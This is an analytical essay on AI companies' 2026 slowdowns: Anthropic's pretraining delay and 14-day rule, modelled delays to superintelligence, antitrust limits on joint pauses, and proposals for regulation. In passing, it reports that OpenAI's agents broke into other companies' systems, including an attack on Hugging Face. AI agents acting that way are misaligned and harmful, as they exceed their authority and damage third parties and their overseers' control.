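OpenAI paused after something had gone visibly wrong, but Anthropic says that its decision to delay pretraining had nothing to do with any incident, or even a credible fear of one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had raised its standards for the next generation of models and didn't yet meet them. The company wanted time to protect the new model's weights from thieves and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably its aims match what its makers intend.

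Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model that it hadn't begun to pretrain. A separate hold applies to releases of finished models, and will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect when somebody is using a model to do harm. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Press reports sometimes confused these measures. CyberScoop, for example, opened its story as if the six-week delay applied to the public release of a finished model.

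The 14-day rule is different because it recurs. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, so safety teams have a better model than capability teams during those two weeks. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the period might grow (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

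Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and Mathur reports that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post argued that the transfers made the announcement more than a delay. That seems right, because the six weeks end in January, but a senior researcher who moves to security may not work on the next several models. However, some of this work protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. The company says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which it would have had good reason to do even without a slowdown.

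Anthropic's written policy probably didn't require the delay. Constantin notes that it came weeks after Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In its February policy, Anthropic promised a delay at about that point only if it was well ahead or its rivals were careful. It was doubtful that Anthropic was well ahead, and the summer's incidents make it hard to believe that its rivals were careful. Anthropic therefore did more than its weakened promise required, which suggests that such policies are a poor guide to whether a company will do more or less than it promised.

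### What the slowdowns cost

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down loses them ground to competitors. The loss is hard to quantify. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. If he is right, Anthropic still kept some of its lead.

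He called the six-week delay "very substantial" compared with the gap between companies. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month gap, but less than a quarter of a six-month one. Both figures assume that the next model will arrive six weeks late and that nobody else loses any time. OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days, or about three and a half weeks. The companies stopped different things, so one can't simply subtract the figures, but Anthropic has probably lost less than six weeks relative to OpenAI.

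By the end of November, there was no sign that Google had slowed down in response to Anthropic's delay. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's announcement. Google said that the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. The day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement. Google must have started work on these models well before the delay, so their release isn't a case of replacement. But it shows how quickly customers could find a good alternative if Anthropic's models fell behind.

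Anthropic's customers had hardly noticed a gap by then. Tech Trenches points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. A company can improve and sell a model for some time without pretraining a new one. The commercial cost of starting late will therefore appear mainly in 2027, when Anthropic would otherwise have been selling the new model, so nobody can measure it yet.

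### What investors knew

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after an $81 billion offering. The shares opened at $111.50, about a third above the offer price. On the morning of 30 November, when the delay made headlines, they rose about 7 percent.

Funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy Anthropic shares that day, because the index company was adding Anthropic at the close of trading. The rise in the share price is therefore weak evidence that investors approved of caution. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay.

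A second reason to distrust the figure is that investors could read about the delay three weeks before the listing. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

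The listing is therefore better evidence than the price on 30 November. Investors put tens of billions of dollars into a company that had just told them it was deliberately holding back its next model. That counts against the claim that capital markets won't tolerate any restraint. However, investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, in which case their reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to a longer one.

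### How much later would dangerous AI arrive?

When a company considers slowing down to protect the public, it has to weigh its own losses against how much the slowdown would delay AI progress. The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate that delay with a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026) gives the project's estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Two other researchers, Gould and Bostock (2026), ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long waiting periods would postpone superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The longer waiting periods in the table are the ones that Amodei wants Congress to impose on the whole industry.

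| Restriction | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
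| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians, so in half of the model's runs the delay is longer.

In the first row, six weeks of delay produce less than three days of benefit, apparently because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, so a run that starts in January can produce a better model than one that started in November would have. Later models may hardly be delayed.

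The 14-day rule has more effect because Anthropic would apply it repeatedly. But each wait delays research by less than 14 days because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model they already have. Suppose a new model would make research 20 percent faster than the previous one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do 14 days' work instead of the 16.8 they would have done with the new one. Once they have the new model, they need about 2.3 days to make up the difference, which is the actual delay. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait would delay them by a week. The rule therefore slows research more as AI contributes more to it, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow it down.

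These estimates deserve considerable caution. Lifland says the project probably slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and that its figures for 60 to 90 days are highly uncertain. Those figures also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic keeping the rule until AI has taken over the research, but the company has so far promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock's results aren't independent confirmation, because they come from the same model. If AI speeds up research less than the AI Futures Project expects, a waiting period would also achieve less.

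The world may also gain less than the table shows if Anthropic follows the rule and a rival just behind it doesn't, because the rival could reach the same capabilities on its own schedule.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. A delay can use up a large part of a company's lead and still postpone the danger by only a few days, which would be a poor result if the delay had no other benefit. But Anthropic said it wanted the time to make one model harder to steal and better aligned. Lifland explicitly counted only the delay in capabilities, so his estimate leaves out any progress Anthropic makes on either goal.

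### Could outsiders tell a pause from a slow month?

A software developer who uses Anthropic's products asks on the blog Tech Trenches how anyone outside the company would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original date in November, and nobody will see pretraining begin. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that the delay might not slow Anthropic down, because the company may have just finished pretraining one group of models and have been about to spend the winter on the later stages of training anyway.

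Tech Trenches itself gives the best reply to its criticism. It accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal trouble. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose an outright lie. But the November date may have been optimistic, which is likelier than a lie and which neither safeguard would catch. If the run would have slipped to December anyway, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks.

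Embedded evaluators could settle some of this by comparing the original schedule with the new one and checking which research projects used a new model during its first 14 days. Anthropic has taken in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and METR worked inside the company from August to late October. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will make these checks or publish a record of them. Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public may have to trust the findings of even a careful inspection without seeing the evidence.

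The blog's other charge, that Anthropic's warnings always appear next to a product launch or a financing event, is weaker. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic released major models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus in October and listed its shares in November. An essay published on almost any day that autumn would have appeared within a few weeks of one of these events.

A fairer question is whether Anthropic accepts a loss when it has a choice. Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its choice made by circumstances. Circumstances also largely forced OpenAI's pauses. After its models had broken into other companies' systems, continuing as before would have risked more break-ins,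 lawsuits and a harsher response from governments, so pausing took less self-denial than it would have without an incident.

### How far a halt is from a pause

By the end of November, Altman and Amodei were both still running their companies, and neither slowdown had ruined the business. AI executives can therefore no longer plausibly say that every unilateral pause is impossible, though they could still argue that a company cannot pause for long.

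Anthropic's delays used up part of its lead, which a leader can do and still win in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled. Stopping seems to become difficult when a rival could overtake the company in the meantime. None of these companies is known to have deliberately stopped for so long that it expected this to happen. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei's figures suggest, a six-month stop would probably have put Anthropic behind a rival.

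A halt would also make it harder for Anthropic to pay its computing bills, which a short delay would barely affect. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Its spending commitments of about $900 billion equal almost 14 years of revenue at that rate. If it spread the spending evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. During a six-week delay, it can use the chips for other research or for serving customers. In a halt, it could keep selling its existing models for a while, but it would gradually lose customers as competitors improved theirs, and it would still owe the computing bills. Anthropic might be able to renegotiate its contracts or sell the spare capacity, though the most likely buyers would include its rivals.

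Staff had little reason to revolt in 2026, either. OpenAI's engineers had flaws to fix and could expect to resume training models within weeks, and Anthropic's have been moving to other projects within the company. OpenAI's employees behaved differently in 2023, when they thought the company might not survive. Nobody knows how many researchers would stay at a company that had permanently stopped building frontier models.

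Some people who accept that Anthropic could stop still think it shouldn't. The commenter who defended the announcement under StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. In that case, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by dropping out. This is a reason for Anthropic to be unwilling to stop rather than unable, and it depends on Anthropic being right that it is the more careful company. Its competitors can make the same calculation in their own favor, and at least one of the companies must be wrong.

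Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it did so while a rival was overtaking it, that would be much stronger evidence of how much competitive pressure a company can withstand than anything that happened in 2026.

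## Can rivals agree to stop together?

Each AI company that slowed down in 2026 decided to do so alone and risked losing ground to the others. If they all stopped together, none would fall behind. They could try to arrange this through an industry programme, a private agreement or a law. Industry programmes have a mixed record, and a private agreement to slow down could well break American antitrust law. A law could bind every company in the United States, but the president doesn't want one, and it wouldn't bind developers in China.

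### Two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and transport. In the programme's first decade, the association didn't require outside inspections and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

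In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether firms that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, cut their pollution faster than other firms. They followed about 3,600 chemical plants owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that larger plants must report to the government. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than average, and they cleaned up more slowly than firms that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

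Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent but cut its accidents by more than half. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while few people notice a plant's routine emissions.

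The nuclear industry had an even stronger reason to worry about its weakest member. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, inspect and grade each plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO kept the grades from the public but showed each company's grades to a meeting of chief executives every year. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s, though stricter government regulation was partly responsible.

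The executives believed that another bad accident anywhere could close every plant. If each of 50 operators has a 1 percent chance of such an accident, an operator whose own plants are perfectly safe still has a 39 percent chance of being closed down by someone else's accident. So it has good reason to spend time and money on making the others safer.

INPO had two other advantages. Most electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so they could help each other without losing customers. INPO also had the backing of a powerful regulator. INPO complained privately for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

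AI companies have some of the same reasons to watch each other. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. But no government shut down the industry, so a careless company hasn't yet done its rivals much harm. AI companies also compete for the same customers, which makes them more like chemical companies than nuclear operators.

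### When an agreement to be careful is illegal

AI companies that want to slow down together face the same legal obstacle that Citigroup faced under Charles Prince in 2007. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts apply one of two tests. An agreement that only limits what competitors produce is automatically illegal, almost regardless of motive. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

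Even under the second test, safety is a poor defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true. Justice Stevens wrote that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Anyone who thought competition was harmful in an industry had to persuade Congress.

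Judges have reason to distrust rivals who agree on how fast to improve their products. In 1969 the US government sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had agreed to share patents, and the government said they had also agreed that none would install the equipment before the others. They settled that autumn without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain competition in this way.

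European carmakers did something similar forty years later. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Between 2009 and 2014 they colluded to avoid competing on it, partly by coordinating the size of the tanks that held the cleaning fluid. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

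The carmakers held back the safer technology, whereas AI companies would hold back the more dangerous one. This difference is real, but a court can't always detect it. An agreement that every company will meet the same safety standard could also become an understanding that none will exceed it. The engineers, like the AI companies, also said they were protecting the public.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

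Rivals can usually set technical standards together and share information about dangers. When the Commission fined the carmakers, it also told them that some of their cooperation had been acceptable, such as standardising the opening for refilling the cleaning fluid. In the United States, a 2014 policy statement lets competitors exchange technical details of cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that AI companies could share information about weaknesses in their models in much the same way, but that discussing release dates, investment in training or the pace of progress would be riskier. Holland & Knight advises that a court would view a promise to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

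A government can also order every company to slow down, so the companies don't need to agree among themselves. The Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to lobby together for a law that restricts them all. The treaty that ended most CFC production worked in roughly this way.

The third route is an exemption from antitrust law. Congress created one in 1950 for companies that follow certain voluntary agreements approved by the government for national defence. Officials can't create an exemption themselves. They can publish guidance, or tell a company that they don't intend to sue over a particular plan, but customers and state governments may still sue.

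In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, was more welcoming. He said the department was considering new guidance and would meet any company with a concern, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Two former antitrust chiefs, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, thought existing law was good enough.

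The European Union's antitrust chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This may be true of risks that customers notice, but the argument is much less convincing for a worldwide disaster.

The companies disagreed about whether they needed a legal exemption to cooperate. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Both positions make sense if companies can already legally discuss safety but would need an exemption to agree to slow down.

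Customers sued four AI companies within a week of Amodei's essay. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers accused the companies of conspiring to slow down and so reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs did not object to any company slowing down on its own. Their main evidence was that the leaders of the other three companies had publicly supported Amodei on the day he published. This evidence looks thin, because praising an essay isn't the same as agreeing to hold back a product. But plaintiffs who win such a case can recover three times their damages, so companies have reason to be careful about what they say to each other.

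### What people proposed in 2026

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they weren't asking for a slowdown yet. Amodei, of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

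The signatures are some evidence that staff might accept a joint slowdown, which matters because OpenAI's staff overruled its board in 2023. But by an early count, only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

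Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

On 30 November Amodei added five principles for a federal law:

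- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period. (Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a small trial of this.)
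- The government would restrain the overall pace, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable or by blocking models that reach a dangerous level without good enough safeguards.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers the second version of the last principle. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project see more promise in limiting computing power. Inspectors can count chips, but deciding whether safeguards are good enough takes judgment, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes. However, researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, which weakens a limit on computing power.

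The waiting period would need a careful definition of "much more capable". Otherwise a company could improve its models in small steps, none large enough to trigger the wait.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal later that day. They want to limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence and raise that limit as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it could control the risks of that level, starting by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests tracking intelligence with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Pachocki conceded that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes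 it a poor basis for a shared limit until they agree on a method.

Altman and Brockman also want the industry to share safety standards, because a careful company would otherwise lose to careless ones. But UA.News reports that they don't explain what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI. It may still matter a little to prosecutors. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), a Justice Department memo of 3 December drew on the accord in describing the internal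 controls companies should have. The department added that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI.

| Proposal | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a firm that defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | The evaluators | Bad publicity, if the evaluators can publish |
| Agreements between companies, then countries | Whoever joins | Evaluators inside companies; not settled between countries | Not settled |
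| Amodei's five principles | Every frontier company in the US, if Congress acts | An agency, licensed testers and evaluators | The agency could block its models |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The whole industry, if it agrees | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House Accord | The signatories, voluntarily | An outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

Of these proposals, only the five principles include a penalty that could stop a company that wanted to continue, but they are the furthest from taking effect.

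### Can an inspector work for the company?

Most of these plans depend on someone being able to check whether a company is keeping its word. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) describes Anthropic's embedded evaluators as having badges, desks, laptops and the right to publish bad news. The newspaper considers the promise credible because it requires money, limits management's freedom and puts secrets at risk.

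Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because federal examiners were working inside Citigroup in 2007 and didn't prevent its losses. Bank examiners also have government authority, whereas an evaluator a company invites in can't order it to stop.

An evaluator's funding may also affect its judgment. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose might hesitate to publish something damaging, as New York's garages hesitated to fail their regular customers' cars. METR, another of Anthropic's evaluators, says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article notes that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works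 at Anthropic. Neither arrangement proves that an evaluator is biased. A law could reduce the suspicion by having the government choose the evaluators and charge every company a fee to pay them.

### Who gains from the rules?

Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. The newspaper borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which both groups supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted less competition. In this case, the newspaper argues, the same people have both moral and commercial motives. Aidan Gomez,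 co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

The objection is strongest against fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $200 million a year, a company with revenue of $65 billion would spend 0.3 percent of it on them, while one with revenue of $1 billion would spend 20 percent. But a law can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require ongoing review by licensed outside organisations only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X. The article still warns that too few organisations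 may qualify to do the reviews, which could leave companies waiting for months.

A speed limit is also a poor way to protect the leading companies. If only the most capable models have to wait, the companies just behind can use the time to catch up. A rule that benefits incumbents may still be good. DuPont expected to profit from the treaty limiting CFCs, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer.

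Some of Amodei's requests would burden Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he thinks obeying a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Still, Anthropic's lobbying will be better evidence of its intentions than an essay. A draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

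### Would China use the time to catch up?

The AI Futures Project expects Amodei's waiting period to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. If the United States leads China by six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, it could probably adopt the waiting period on its own and stay ahead.

A longer slowdown would be harder to fit within that lead. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but one extra year would use up even a 12-month lead. He would try to slow China down by restricting exports of advanced chips, which might preserve the lead but could also make an agreement less likely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

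Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, longer than any lead the United States could have over China. They would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

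By pausing, the United States risks using up months of its lead and getting nothing in return. Lifland's plan limits this loss by ending the pause if China refuses to cooperate. It also gives China a chance to respond, which matters if both countries are in an assurance game, where each would stop if it trusted the other to. But each would need a way to check on the other, and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to admit embedded evaluators from American organisations. The two governments have at least agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

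Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If it takes about a year, a law in one country may achieve most of what is needed, but if it takes ten, success would depend almost entirely on China.

### If the president refuses

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and later vowed never to "stifle" the industry. He can veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house, so a federal speed limit and an antitrust exemption are both unlikely while he holds this position. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further than Amodei by proposing a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI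 Slowdown*.

Other governments can act without Trump. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had written much of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the Act doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models.

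David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that their two companies were so far ahead that they needed nobody's permission, and that they would benefit from slowing down because customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits.

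Sacks is right that each company may lawfully slow down on its own. However, he told the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, which is the kind of agreement that antitrust law may forbid. His advice also assumes that Google and the others are too far behind to take advantage, but Google released four frontier models that autumn.

Firms can legally get part of the benefit of an agreement without making one. Anthropic could slow down, let evaluators publish the evidence, and leave OpenAI to decide whether to do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, two firms that can see each other stop may both do so without a deal. This depends on each company learning quickly what the other has done, but OpenAI was slow to disclose that its September pause had ended.
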